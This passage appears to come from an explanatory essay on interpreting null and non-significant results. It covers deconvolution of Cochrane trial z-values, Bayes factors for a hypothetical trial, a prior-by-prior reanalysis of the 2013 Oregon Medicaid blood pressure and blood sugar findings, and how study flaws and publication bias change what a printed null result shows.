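z = (true effect / SE) + chance error with a standard deviation of 1

The term in brackets is called the signal-to-noise ratio. It also fixes the trial's power against the true effect. A ratio of zero means 5% power, and a ratio of 2.8 means 80%. The method, called deconvolution, has four steps:

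1. Collect the z-value of every trial.
2. Fit a curve to them. A mixture of four normal curves, all centred on zero, fits well.
3. Remove the chance error. Variances of independent quantities add, so subtracting 1 from the variance of each curve leaves the distribution of the signal-to-noise ratios.
4. Draw a million signal-to-noise ratios from that distribution and add a random error to each, which gives a million imaginary trials whose true effects are known.

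| | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Curve 3 | Curve 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 32% | 31% | 30% | 7% |
| Standard deviation of the z-values | 1.17 | 1.74 | 2.38 | 5.73 |
| Standard deviation of the signal-to-noise ratios | 0.61 | 1.42 | 2.16 | 5.64 |

For the first curve, for example, 1.17 squared is 1.37. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.37, whose square root is 0.61.

The median power against the true effect was 13%, and only 12% of trials reached 80% power. *A New Look at P-values for RCTs* (van Zwet, Schwab and colleagues, 2024), the slides for a talk on the work, puts the average power at 29%. Average power has to match the share of significant results, which was also 29%. The other 71% of results were null, and in 71% of these (the same figure by coincidence) the estimate had the same sign as the true effect. The sign is more reliable for null results closer to the significance threshold.

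| p-value | Share of all trials | Estimate has the right sign | Median ratio of estimate to true effect | An identical trial would be significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 7% | 91% | 1.74 | 26% |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 33% | 79% | 1.67 | 15% |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 6% | 66% | 1.19 | 10% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 6% | 59% | 0.68 | 7% |
| 0.90 to 1 | 6% | 52% | 0.12 | 6% |

So when a typical trial just misses significance, with a p-value of 0.07, a reader should be about 91% sure that the estimate is in the right direction, and should expect the true effect to be a good deal smaller. In these trials, estimates are exaggerated just as much among null results with p-values below 0.50 as among significant results, although people usually associate exaggeration with significance.

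*Understanding p-values* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, describes two readings of a p-value and accepts both. The classical reading assumes an effect of zero, while the other averages over the effects that trials have in practice, which amounts to using the Cochrane distribution as a prior.

The distribution is a limited guide to whether treatments work because it puts no probability on an effect of exactly zero, so every estimate has either the right sign or the wrong one. If some treatments do nothing, the 71% includes cases where there was no right sign to find. Low power doesn't show that the trials were too small either, because a small effect also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio.

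Mayo made a related point in the comments on another post, *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023). Researchers plan for 80% or 90% power against an effect they would not want to miss, which need not be the effect they expect. A well-designed trial of a disappointing treatment can therefore have low power against the true effect.

Others in the discussion doubted that researchers should use old trials to adjust the estimate from a new one. One commenter cited a trial from a paper by van Zwet, Lu Tian and Robert Tibshirani, with a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.55 to 1.02). Adjusting it with the Cochrane distribution moves the estimate closer to no effect, at 0.84 (0.62 to 1.07). The commenter feared that such adjustments would put researchers with better methods at a disadvantage by pulling their estimates towards those of weaker studies. Van Zwet replied that a reader can take into account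 that a study is unusually good, but that treating it like any other is often a reasonable start. Another commenter observed that all researchers could claim their own study is special, including those whose trials are already in the database. On average over the database, the adjusted estimates were about twice as efficient as the raw ones, roughly the gain from doubling every trial's sample size.

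The choice of reference collection still matters. *Evidenced-Based Prior for Estimating the Treatment Effect of Phase III Randomized Trials* builds a similar prior from large cancer trials alone and reports that their median power was 49%, far above the Cochrane figure, although 65% of them fell short of 80% power. In 34 (17%) of 199 cancer trials that had been interpreted as showing no benefit, the probability that the new treatment was better was above 90%. Using the Cochrane distribution for such a trial would usually pull its estimate too far towards zero.

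Significant results can mislead too. Efthimiou and colleagues reanalysed 234 significant results from cancer trials, and in 25 of them (11%) found less than a 50% chance that the treatment reduced the hazard by 20% or more.

### One trial, several answers

In a hypothetical trial, researchers plan for 90% power to detect a 5-percentage-point drop in the death rate, which requires a standard error of about 1.54 points. The estimated drop is also 1.54 points, so z is 1 and the p-value is 0.32. Each row below shows one of these methods applied to this result.

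| Comparison or question | Answer |
|---|---|
| No effect against the planned drop of 5 points | 7.5 to 1 for no effect |
| No effect against half the planned drop | 1.4 to 1 for the drop |
| No effect against the observed drop | 1.6 to 1 for the drop |
| No effect against every pair of death rates, all equally likely | 16 to 1 for no effect |
| Probability of any drop, flat prior | 84% |
| Probability of any drop, Cochrane distribution | 76% |

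The first two answers come from the same formula. With a planned effect of 3.24 standard errors, A²/2 is 5.25, and subtracting z × A leaves 2.01. The exponential of 2.01 is 7.5, so the evidence favors no effect by 7.5 to 1. With half the planned effect, A²/2 is 1.31 and z × A is 1.62. The difference is −0.31, so the ratio is 0.74, which favors the assumed effect by 1.4 to 1. Halving the assumed effect therefore reverses the direction of the evidence, and doctors could easily disagree by a factor of two about what to expect of a new drug.

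All six answers are correct and compatible with one another. The planned drop is almost ruled out, with a probability of about 1% under a flat prior and well below 1% under the Cochrane distribution. A drop of at least 2.5 points has a probability of 27% under the flat prior and 9% under the Cochrane distribution. A small drop remains more likely than a small rise. The 16 to 1 in the fourth row is mostly evidence against differences that nobody expected, such as a treatment that halves or doubles the death rate.

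### Small effects or none

Perneger and Gayet-Ageron read their ratios above 100 as conclusive evidence that a treatment has no effect. To check this, suppose that every trial had 90% power for its planned effect. The middle column below gives the ratios that null results would produce if no treatment had any effect. The last column gives the ratios they would produce if every treatment had some effect, drawn from the Cochrane distribution and as likely to be harmful as beneficial.

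| Ratio for no effect over the planned effect | The 169 published results | If every effect were zero | If effects followed the Cochrane distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 91% | 97% | 94% |
| Above 10 | 69% | 84% | 78% |
| Above 100 | 52% | 58% | 57% |
| Above 1,000 | 30% | 29% | 34% |

The two imaginary worlds give nearly the same figures, and the published results are close to both. The calculation is rough because real trials differ in their planned power. But it shows that we should expect a large share of high ratios even if no treatment has an effect of exactly zero, provided that true effects are usually much smaller than the effects trials are planned to detect. In the Cochrane distribution, the median signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.8, while a trial with 90% power is designed for a ratio of 3.24, so the typical true effect would be about a quarter of the planned one.

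The wound infection trial in the first table is a good test of the advice to stop research at a ratio of 100. The researchers hoped that chlorhexidine would cut infections by a third compared with iodine, and the data count against a cut that large by 15,132 to 1. They count against a cut of a tenth by only 1.4 to 1. There is no good reason to repeat the trial to look for the larger benefit. A trial with 90% power to detect the smaller one would need nearly seven times as many patients, so whether to run it depends on whether preventing one infection in ten would justify a trial of that size.

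## What should readers have concluded from the Oregon Medicaid experiment?

A randomised study in Oregon found no statistically significant improvement in the blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar of people who got Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. American economists, journalists and bloggers argued about these results for weeks in May 2013, when many states were about to extend Medicaid to more adults under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 (Obamacare).

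### The lottery

In 2008 Oregon had room for about 10,000 more adults in one of its Medicaid programmes, and almost 90,000 people joined the waiting list. The state drew about 30,000 names by lottery. Winners could apply, and those who met the conditions, including an income below the federal poverty level, got coverage with no charges for care. *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) compared 6,387 winners with 5,842 people who were not drawn. About two years after the lottery, interviewers in the Portland area took participants' blood pressure, collected dried blood spots and asked about depression and money.

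Winning the lottery raised the chance of having Medicaid by only 24.1 percentage points, because many winners never applied or did not qualify, and some people in the control group got Medicaid in other ways. To estimate the effect of coverage itself, the researchers in essence divided the difference between the two groups by 0.241. This assumes that the lottery changed people's health only by changing who had Medicaid.

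| Outcome | Control group | Change with Medicaid (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 119.3 | −0.52 (−2.97 to 1.93) | 0.68 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 76.0 | −0.81 (−2.65 to 1.04) | 0.39 |
| Elevated blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.33 points (−7.16 to 4.49) | 0.65 |
| Total cholesterol (mg/dl) | 204.1 | 2.20 (−3.44 to 7.84) | 0.45 |
| High total cholesterol | 14.1% | −2.43 points (−7.75 to 2.89) | 0.37 |
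| Average glycated haemoglobin | 5.3% | 0.01 points (−0.09 to 0.11) | 0.82 |
| Glycated haemoglobin of 6.5% or more | 5.1% | −0.93 points (−4.44 to 2.59) | 0.61 |
| Positive screening for depression | 30.0% | −9.15 points (−16.70 to −1.60) | 0.02 |
| Medical costs above 30% of income | 5.5% | −4.48 points (−8.26 to −0.69) | 0.02 |
| Borrowed or skipped bills to pay for care | 24.4% | −14.22 points (−21.02 to −7.43) | below 0.001 |

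Doctors diagnose diabetes when glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar control, reaches 6.5%. None of the results for the seven physical measures was statistically significant, but the results for depression and finances were, and the financial benefit was large.

### "No effect" and "revise downwards"

Some readers made the usual mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. A columnist in Slate (2013) who had supported expanding insurance wrote that Medicaid "had no effect" on conditions that good care should improve, and that it was time for liberals to "eat some humble pie".

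The journalist Megan McArdle, a critic of Obamacare, was more careful. McArdle wrote in The Daily Beast's *Study: Giving People Government Health Insurance May Not Make them Any Healthier* that the result did not show that Medicaid has no effect on health, and that a small benefit was more likely than none. But Obamacare's supporters had predicted large and significant improvements in blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol, and said that the law would save tens of thousands of lives a year. McArdle argued that if a trial of 12,000 people is too small to find a benefit, the benefit is probably small. Good Bayesians, whether they supported or opposed Obamacare, should therefore think it less likely than before that the law would make Americans healthier.

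The figure of 12,000 overstates how informative the study was. Dividing the raw difference by 0.241 makes both the estimate and its standard error about four times as large, so precision (the inverse of the squared standard error) falls by a factor of 17. The study was roughly as informative as a trial of 710 people in which everyone had the insurance status they were randomly assigned. The published intervals support this. Systolic pressure had a standard deviation of 16.9 between participants, so two groups of 355 would give a standard error of 16.9 × √(2/355), or 1.27, close to the 1.25 implied by the interval in the table.

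The same division led McArdle to make a mistake elsewhere. McArdle took 1.33% of all 6,387 winners and concluded that 85 extra people had brought their blood pressure under control. But the estimate of 1.33 points applies only to the roughly 1,540 people who gained coverage through the lottery, so the right number is about 20.

### "Too small by a factor of 23"

Kevin Drum, a blogger at the magazine *Mother Jones*, thought the headlines were misleading in the opposite direction. In *Followup*, he pointed out that fewer people with Medicaid had high blood pressure, high cholesterol or high blood sugar, and summed up the result as "Possibly positive but inconclusive". Aaron Carroll, a paediatrician, and Austin Frakt, a health economist, made much the same case in *Oregon and Medicaid and Evidence and CHILL, PEOPLE!*, on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. Both favoured expanding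 Medicaid.

Drum, Carroll and Frakt quoted the shares of people above a clinical cut-off, which all moved in Medicaid's favour. But average total cholesterol rose by 2.20 and average glycated haemoglobin by 0.01. Neither rise means much by itself, but someone who counts favourable non-significant estimates has to count the unfavourable ones too.

Frakt then calculated the study's power to detect a 20% cut in the number of people with elevated blood sugar, or about 16 people out of 80, which Drum had suggested the researchers might have hoped for. Frakt's first attempt, in The Incidental Economist's *Power calculations for the Oregon Medicaid study*, compared 6,000 people without Medicaid with 1,500 who had it and found that the sample was too small by a factor of five. This calculation left out most of the precision lost through the lottery. The Incidental Economist's *Updated power calculation*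 corrected for that loss and put the factor at 23.

The published interval supports the correction. The standard error for the share of people with elevated blood sugar is 1.79 points, and a 20% cut is 1.02 points, so the study had about 9% power to detect it. It would have needed about 24 times as many people for 80% power. The study was also underpowered for blood pressure, but less so. In *More Medicaid study power calculations (our rejected NEJM letter)*, published in The Incidental Economist, Sam Richardson, Carroll and Frakt simulated the study 10,000 times for each effect size. They found that it had 39.3% power to detect a 30% cut in elevated blood pressure and would have needed 36,100 people for 80% power.

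Whether the Oregon results should have changed readers' minds depends on what they had expected, because the study had low power for small effects and high power for large ones. Katherine Baicker, the study's lead author, made this point in a reply to Frakt, who had concluded that the physical results were uninformative and that "no resetting of priors" was justified. Her reply is printed in The Incidental Economist's *What about power for the blood pressure result?*. Two studies from the 1980s followed poor Californians who lost Medicaid and found changes in diastolic pressure of 6 to 9 mm Hg. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which from the 1970s randomly gave families more or less generous insurance, found a fall of 3 mm Hg among low-income participants. Oregon's interval excludes any fall above 2.65 mm Hg.

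Carroll objected on The Incidental Economist that these comparisons mix different kinds of people. RAND's blood pressure results came from participants with hypertension, whose systolic pressure averaged 137 even with free care. In Oregon the average was 119, which is normal, and most people had no high blood pressure to lower. Baicker had conceded part of this and gave a figure for participants whose doctors had diagnosed hypertension before the lottery. Among them, the study could exclude only reductions above 3.2 mm Hg. On this fairer comparison, the study excludes the Californian figures but just barely fails to exclude RAND's figure of 3.

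### Every outcome or none

Jim Manzi, who founded a company that helps businesses run experiments, objected that Drum, Frakt and others gave weight to the favourable non-significant estimates but not to the unfavourable ones. In his Daily Beast article *How Not to Cherry-Pick the Results of the Oregon Study (Ultrawonkish)*, he argued that readers must apply the 95% threshold to every outcome or to none. If they apply it, the study showed no significant gain in physical health, and if they drop it, they must also accept that Medicaid raised smoking by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.18) and raised the predicted risk of heart disease among people who were already ill by 1.6 points (p = 0.24). Both estimates are closer to significance than any of the favourable estimates for physical health.

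Drum replied in Mother Jones' *A Small Rant About the Meaning of Significant vs. "Significant"* that a single significance threshold for everything was fine, but that the honest summary for ordinary readers was that the study "drew no conclusions" about physical health. This goes too far the other way, because the study did exclude a 6 mm Hg fall in blood pressure.

Manzi's demand for consistency is fair, but readers have a third option. They can update on every result with the same formula, in which the weight given to each result depends on the prior and the standard error. Someone who doubts that insurance affects smoking much in either direction might have a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. After seeing the Oregon estimate, this reader should expect a rise of 1.1 points and put a 72% probability on smoking having risen at all. The same formula applies to the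 significant results. A reader who expected Medicaid to cut depression by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3, should now expect a cut of about 5.3 points, well below the 9.15 in the headlines.

Manzi also preferred to compare all lottery winners with all losers if people who apply for coverage differ much from those who don't. This makes every effect about a quarter as large, but the standard errors shrink by the same proportion, so the strength of the evidence does not change.

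### What did anyone predict?

The forum argument about coin tosses, aspirin and vitamin D described earlier began with this study. One commenter held that supporters had promised a large effect and could not now settle for a small one. Others asked what supporters had actually predicted. The best-known claim was an estimate that 22,000 Americans died in 2006 because they lacked insurance. Spread over 47 million uninsured people, that is 4.7 deaths a year for every 10,000. At that rate, coverage would have prevented about one death among the 1,540 people in the study who gained it through the lottery, over an average of 17 months. The Oregon interviews could hardly have tested that claim, and few supporters had predicted a specific effect on blood pressure or blood sugar.

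McArdle and Frakt both told readers what to do with their priors without stating one. Here are three possible priors for each outcome.

The first is based on the effect of diabetes drugs. Baicker and colleagues cite trials in which these drugs lowered glycated haemoglobin by about 1 percentage point. Medicaid raised the share of people taking them by 5.4 percentage points, so average glycated haemoglobin across everyone should fall by about 0.05 percentage points. A standard deviation of 0.03 points allows for the wide interval around the 5.4 estimate (1.4 to 9.5) and for patients taking their pills less reliably than trial participants.

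For blood pressure, the same arithmetic predicts almost no change. If a drug lowers diastolic pressure by 5 mm Hg, a typical result in trials, a rise of 0.66 percentage points in the share of people taking one lowers the average by 0.03 mm Hg. That leaves out better treatment for people who already had a prescription. Applying RAND's 3 mm Hg reduction to the 16% of participants with elevated pressure would include it, and gives a fall of 0.5. A prior centred on a fall of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.25, puts both estimates within about one standard deviation of its centre. These priors use the study's own counts of who got treated, so they suit a reader who knows those counts but has not yet seen the measurements.

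The second prior is a hopeful advocate's. For diastolic pressure, it applies RAND's 3 mm Hg to everybody, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts the lower of the Californian figures two standard deviations away. For blood sugar, it is based on McArdle's description of the supporters. A fall had to reach 0.10 points to be significant in this study, so anyone who predicted a significant result should have expected at least that. The prior is therefore centred on a fall of 0.10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

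The third is a sceptic's prior, centred on zero for both outcomes, with standard deviations of 0.5 mm Hg and 0.03 points.

The data are the estimates in the table above, with standard errors of 0.94 for diastolic pressure and 0.051 for average glycated haemoglobin. The last column gives the total variation distance between the prior and the posterior, in percentage points.

| Outcome and reader | Expected change, before and after | Probability of any fall, before and after | Distance moved |
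|---|---|---|---|
| Diastolic pressure, treatment prior | −0.25 → −0.29 | 84% → 88% | 6 |
| Diastolic pressure, hopeful advocate | −3.0 → −1.4 | 98% → 96% | 55 |
| Diastolic pressure, sceptic | 0 → −0.18 | 50% → 66% | 16 |
| Blood sugar, treatment prior | −0.05 → −0.035 | 95% → 91% | 22 |
| Blood sugar, hopeful advocate | −0.10 → −0.046 | 98% → 90% | 48 |
| Blood sugar, sceptic | 0 → 0.003 | 50% → 46% | 8 |

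The hopeful advocate should revise their beliefs the most. The fall in blood pressure they expect halves, and the probability they give to a fall above 2 mm Hg goes from 75% to 24%. They can still believe that Medicaid lowers blood pressure, but not that it lowers everyone's by as much as RAND's free care did for poor people with hypertension. The data are about 10 times as likely if there was no change as if there was a 3 mm Hg fall.

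Frakt's "no resetting" is close to right for blood pressure, where the belief of a reader who had done the treatment arithmetic moves by 6 points. It is less accurate for average blood sugar. Baicker and colleagues describe the observed decrease as consistent with the expected 0.05, but the average in their table went up by 0.01, and the data favour no change over a fall of 0.05 by 2 to 1. That is weak evidence, about as strong as a null result at 50% power. Frakt is right about Drum's 20% cut in the share of people with elevated blood sugar, since the data favour that cut over no change by only 1.1 to 1.

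McArdle's advice that everyone should revise downwards is wrong for blood pressure. The estimate was a fall of 0.81 mm Hg, so under a normal prior anyone who had expected a smaller fall should now expect a slightly larger one. Sceptics should therefore have become somewhat more inclined to think that Medicaid lowers blood pressure. McArdle's advice is right for blood sugar, for everyone who had expected any improvement.

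### Blood pressure after 2013

In later studies of other measures, the Oregon team found no effect on pulse, obesity or blood markers of chronic inflammation, and no detectable effect on the management of several chronic conditions in the first two years, according to the list of papers on the National Bureau of Economic Research's page *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*. They add that the limits of the sample make further research valuable.

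*Heterogeneous effects of Medicaid coverage on cardiovascular risk factors* reanalysed the Oregon data with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that sorts people by how much a treatment seems to help them, and found a subgroup whose blood pressure improved with Medicaid. A later review, *The High-benefit Approach*, describes the approach. The finding fits Carroll's objection that most participants had no high blood pressure to treat. But a search through subgroups can produce such a result by chance, so it should raise a reader's belief in uneven effects less than the same result in a subgroup named in advance would. The two groups that Baicker and colleagues had named in advance, people over 50 and people with earlier diagnoses, showed no significant change.

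Evidence from the states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 is more favourable. *Association of Economic Policies With Hypertension Management and Control*, a systematic review, found that hypertension treatment and control improved after the expansion. This is consistent with all three posteriors in the table, each of which gives a fall in blood pressure a probability of at least 66%. It does little to show which posterior has the size of the fall right, because the reviewed studies mostly follow people with hypertension, while Oregon's figures average over everyone.

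### Insurance and deaths

The largest later studies measured deaths, which Oregon's interviews could not. *Saved by Medicaid* (Wyse and Meyer, 2025) linked census and tax records for 37 million low-income adults and compared states that expanded Medicaid with states that did not, following a plan registered in advance. Expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and lowered mortality by 2.5%. Dividing the drop in mortality by the rise in enrolment, as in Oregon, gives a 21% lower risk of death for each new enrollee.

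*Health Insurance and Mortality*, a randomised study by Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, supports the same conclusion. The US tax authority sent letters to 3.9 million taxpayers who had paid a penalty for lacking insurance. The letters led more people to get insurance over the next two years, and the extra coverage reduced deaths among middle-aged adults. Researchers writing for UC Davis found that annual mortality among low-income adults approaching 65 fell by 0.132 percentage points, or about 13 deaths per 10,000 people, in states that expanded Medicaid, relative to the change in other states.

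None of the posteriors above predicts a 21% fall in deaths, because an average fall in diastolic pressure of between 0.2 and 1.4 mm Hg would explain only a small part of it. The rest would have to come from other kinds of care or from large benefits to a few very sick people, who would barely affect the averages in a survey of mostly healthy adults. Cancer care may be one source. *Medicaid Expansion Associated With Lower Colorectal Cancer Mortality* (McCormick, 2026) reports a study of patients aged 40 to 64 in which those in expansion states had lower mortality, with some of the largest relative reductions at the most advanced stage. McArdle had thought that any effect on cancer would take decades to appear and then be impossible to detect, because most cancer patients are old enough for Medicare, the public programme for people over 65.

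The 21% may also be too high. Dividing 2.5% by 12 points assumes that the expansion affected only the people who enrolled. It also assumes that they had the same risk of death beforehand as other low-income adults, but sick people have more reason to enrol. If new enrollees were twice as likely to die, saving the same number of lives would reduce their risk by about 10%. According to *Simulated Power Analyses for Observational Studies*, which uses the Medicaid expansion as its test case, significant estimates from low-power studies tend to overstate the true effect. That concern is greater for the smaller studies than for Wyse and Meyer's.

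A reader in 2013 who moved from "Medicaid lowers everyone's blood pressure a lot" to "a little, if at all" had no reason to move back. A reader who took the blood pressure results as evidence that insurance does not save lives had gone beyond the data. The supporters' numbers were still probably too high. NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025) puts Wyse and Meyer's estimate of the lives saved in expansion states at about 27,400, or roughly 3,000 a year, since most of the expansions began in 2014 and the data end in 2022. Supporters had cited 22,000 deaths a year among all uninsured Americans, a much larger group, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide.

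## When should doubts about the study or its publication change the update?

The calculations so far have assumed that each study worked as intended and that readers would have seen its result whatever it was. Readers can seldom be sure of either, but they can include both doubts in Bayes' theorem as probabilities. A possible flaw in the study makes a null result weaker evidence against an effect, while journals' preference for significant results sometimes makes it stronger.

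### Studies that could not have found an effect

Some studies would give a null result whatever the truth. In the tutoring example, the final test might cover material that the tutors never taught, or so few pupils might attend that both groups get nearly the same teaching. Let f be the probability of such a flaw. A flawed study gives a non-significant result 95% of the time whether or not tutoring works, while a sound one misses a real effect with a probability of one minus the power. If tutoring works, then,

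P(null result) = f × (1 − α) + (1 − f) × (1 − power)

Suppose a study of tutoring has 80% power if it is sound, but there is a 30% chance of a flaw that would leave it only a 5% chance of a significant result even if tutoring works. If tutoring works, the probability of a non-significant result is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20, or 0.425. If tutoring does nothing, the probability is still 0.95. The likelihood ratio for no effect is therefore 2.2, compared with 4.75 for a study known to be sound. A reader who starts with a 50% belief that tutoring works should lower it to 31%, instead of 17%.

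A bigger sample does little to offset a possible flaw. As power approaches 100%, the ratio approaches 1/f, where f is the chance of a flaw, so a reader who puts that chance at 30% should never count one null result as more than 3.3 to 1 against an effect. A similar limit applies when the reader knows the estimate, if flawed studies give estimates scattered around zero. The surgical trial of chlorhexidine gave a ratio of 15,132 to 1 against the planned benefit, but the ratio is about 99 to 1 for someone who sees a 1% chance that the trial could not have detected any benefit. Repeating a study helps little if the repeat shares the flaw. Two null results give a combined ratio of 5.0 if each study has its own 30% chance of a flaw, but only 3.0 if both use the same doubtful test.

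A null result is also a reason to suspect the study. In the example, the probability of a flaw rises from 30% to 41% after a null result and falls to 5% after a significant one. For a reader who began 90% confident that tutoring works, a null result raises the probability of a flaw to 60%. This reader can reasonably blame the study more than others do, but their confidence that tutoring works should still fall from 90% to 80%.

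The best way to set f is to use checks that do not depend on the result. Researchers can count how many pupils attended, or see whether the test detects a difference everyone accepts, such as the one between pupils a year apart in age.

Many flaws weaken a study without making it useless. If half the variation in pupils' test scores is noise, a true gain of 0.20 standard deviations shows up as about 0.14, and Study A's power to detect it drops from 98% to 81%. A mistaken model can do more damage. Suppose teachers chose the weakest pupils for tutoring and the researchers did not adjust for it. If those pupils started 0.20 standard deviations behind, the deficit would cancel a real gain of 0.20, and a larger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

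### Offered, received and averaged

Low attendance also changes what a study estimates. Suppose only half the pupils offered tutoring in Study A attended, and nobody else got any. The figure of 0.05 then estimates the effect of being offered tutoring. Dividing it and its standard error by 0.5, as in the Oregon analysis, gives an estimated effect of attending of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10.

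Study A's data favour no effect over an *offer* effect of 0.20 by 55 to 1, but they are equally likely under no effect and under a gain of 0.20 for pupils who attend. A district that plans to offer the programme on the same terms should use the first comparison. A parent who can make sure a child attends needs the second, and can learn very little from Study A.

The average effect can also be near zero because tutoring helps some pupils and harms others. If it raised the scores of half the pupils by 0.20 and lowered those of the other half by 0.20, the average effect would be zero. A study of Study A's size would have 98% power to detect this difference if the researchers had named the two groups in advance. But the effects would cancel only by coincidence, so this explanation should have a low prior unless there is a reason to expect harm.

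More plausibly, a treatment helps some people and does nothing for the rest. If a fifth of pupils gained 0.25 and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.05, Study A's estimate. Even if the right fifth had been named in advance, Study A would have only about 52% power to show that the effect differs between the two groups.

Effects can also vary between places. Work by the economists Hunt Allcott and Sendhil Mullainathan, discussed in a 2015 post on Gelman's blog, found that the sites that choose to join randomised trials differ from others in ways related to the estimated effect. Suppose the effect in Study A's schools typically differs by 0.10 from the effect in the reader's own district. Including that uncertainty raises the standard error from 0.05 to √(0.05² + 0.10²), or 0.11. The ratio against a gain of 0.20 in the reader's district is then 2.2 to 1 instead of 55 to 1.

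### When journals prefer significant results

Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, model how selective publication affects what readers see. Each study has a true effect, drawn from some population of effects, and an estimate that scatters around it. The study gets into print with a probability p(z) that depends only on its z-value. Among printed studies with a given true effect, the density of z-values is

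[p(z) / average of p for that true effect] × φ(z − true effect / SE)

where φ is the standard normal density. Multiplying every publication probability by the same number changes nothing, so only the relative chances matter. In their main illustration, a null result is a tenth as likely to appear as a significant one.

Suppose that researchers test 2,000 different hypotheses, half of them true, with 80% power.

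| | Effect exists | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Studies run | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Significant results, all printed | 800 | 50 |
| Null results | 200 | 950 |
| Null results printed | 20 | 95 |

Of the 115 printed null results, 20 come from studies of real effects and 95 from studies where there was no effect, so a reader who comes across one should put the odds at 4.75 to 1 in favor of no effect. The odds would be the same if every result had been printed, because journals left out nine tenths of the null results in each group.

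Now suppose researchers keep testing a single hypothesis until a journal prints a result. If the effect exists, each attempt has an 82% chance of getting into print, and only 2.4% of first printed results are null. If there is no effect, each attempt has a 14.5% chance, and 66% of first printed results are null. The likelihood ratio is 27, so belief in the effect falls from 50% to under 4%. The printed null result carries more weight here because, if the effect were real, a significant result would very probably have appeared first. If there is no effect, researchers need about seven attempts on average to get a result printed, so a printed null result also suggests that there were unpublished failures.

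In the supplement to the 2017 draft of *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy call these two cases "unrelated parameters" and "common parameters", and treat them as opposite extremes. With unrelated parameters, the posterior is the same as if there were no selection, but with common parameters, the reader must divide the likelihood of each effect size by the chance that a study of an effect that size is published. In the example, this multiplies the ratio for no effect by 0.82 / 0.145, or 5.7, raising it from 4.75 to 27.

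| Printed result | Favours | Each question studied once | One question, repeated until printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null, 80% power | no effect | 4.75 | 27 |
| Null, 20% power | no effect | 1.19 | 2.3 |
| Significant, 80% power | an effect | 16 | 2.8 |
| Significant, 20% power | an effect | 4 | 2.1 |

In the second case, a significant result loses most of its force, because even a useless treatment will eventually produce one.

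The same correction applies when the reader knows the estimate. If Study B were the first published result after repeated attempts of the same size, its ratio in favour of a 0.20 gain would drop from 2.1 to 1.2.

The two cases are easy to mix up. Of the 965 printed studies in the first table, 820 (85%) concern real effects, so someone who learned about the field from its journals might start with an 85% belief in any new hypothesis. If they then multiplied the odds against the hypothesis by 4.75 for a printed null result, they would end at 54% instead of the correct 17%, because the filter has already inflated their prior. They could get 17% either by starting from 50%, the share of real effects among all the hypotheses tested, or by keeping the 85% and multiplying by 27.

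Most questions fall between the extremes. The higher ratio is a better guide for a fashionable hypothesis that many laboratories have probably tested, and the lower one is better for an expensive trial that probably nobody has run before.

### How strong is the filter?

Andrews and Kasy estimate the filter in two ways. The first uses studies that other researchers have repeated. If journals did not select on results, and the original and the repeat were equally large, a significant original with a null repeat would be as common as the reverse. An excess of significant originals with null repeats shows that journals are selecting. The second method compares the results of published studies on a topic by their standard errors. Without selection, the results of imprecise studies should look like those of precise ones with extra noise.

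In the 18 economics experiments that Abadie also used, null results were about 3% as likely to be published as significant ones, so the filter was more than three times as strong as in the example. The second method gave about 4%. After the correction, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, up from 2. In psychology, results significant at the 5% level were over 100 times as likely to be published as those that missed even the 10% level. The filter was much weaker in research on minimum wages, where significant findings of job losses were about three times as likely to be published as null results.

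Suppose researchers keep testing a single question with 80% power. If journals publish null results a third as often as significant ones, a published null result favors no effect by a ratio of 11. If they publish them 3% as often, the ratio is 49. The 3% figure, from economics, probably overstates journals' preference for significant results, because the team that repeated the experiments had picked the most important significant finding from each article. Andrews and Kasy acknowledge that their estimate covers both publication and selection for repeating. They also warn that their method cannot repair a flawed study.

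Broader surveys differ on how serious publication bias is. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) covers more than 68,000 meta-analyses. After adjusting for selection, the median probability that an effect exists fell from 99.9% to 29.7% in economics, but only from 38.0% to 29.7% in medicine. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) cites work by Mathur and VanderWeele, who found that the bias was generally mild in medicine and psychology, except in developmental psychology. It also describes a comparison of 15 psychology topics in which pooled published estimates were nearly three times as large as those from preregistered replications, and three standard corrections hardly narrowed the gap. Any single figure for the strength of the publication filter is therefore a rough guess, and readers should try several.

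### How economists judge a null result

Journals could be filtering out null results, or researchers could be failing to write them up. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) tested how researchers judge studies that differ only in their findings. They invited 14,087 economists at leading institutions to take an online survey, and 480 (3.4%) completed it. About a quarter of those who completed it were doctoral students, and 7% were journal editors.

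Each economist read four short descriptions of hypothetical studies. One described an experiment that gave $8,000 in college aid to some of 1,188 high school graduates from disadvantaged backgrounds. Some economists read that the aid had raised the share completing a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and others read that the increase was 1.1 points. The standard error was 2.9 points in both versions, so only the 6.6-point result was statistically significant. The economists then estimated the study's chance of publication in a named journal, and rated either its quality or its importance.

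| Judgement | Difference for the null result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Chance of publication | −14.1 points (−16.2 to −11.9) |
| Quality | −0.37 standard deviations (−0.50 to −0.25) |
| Importance | −0.33 standard deviations (−0.43 to −0.22) |

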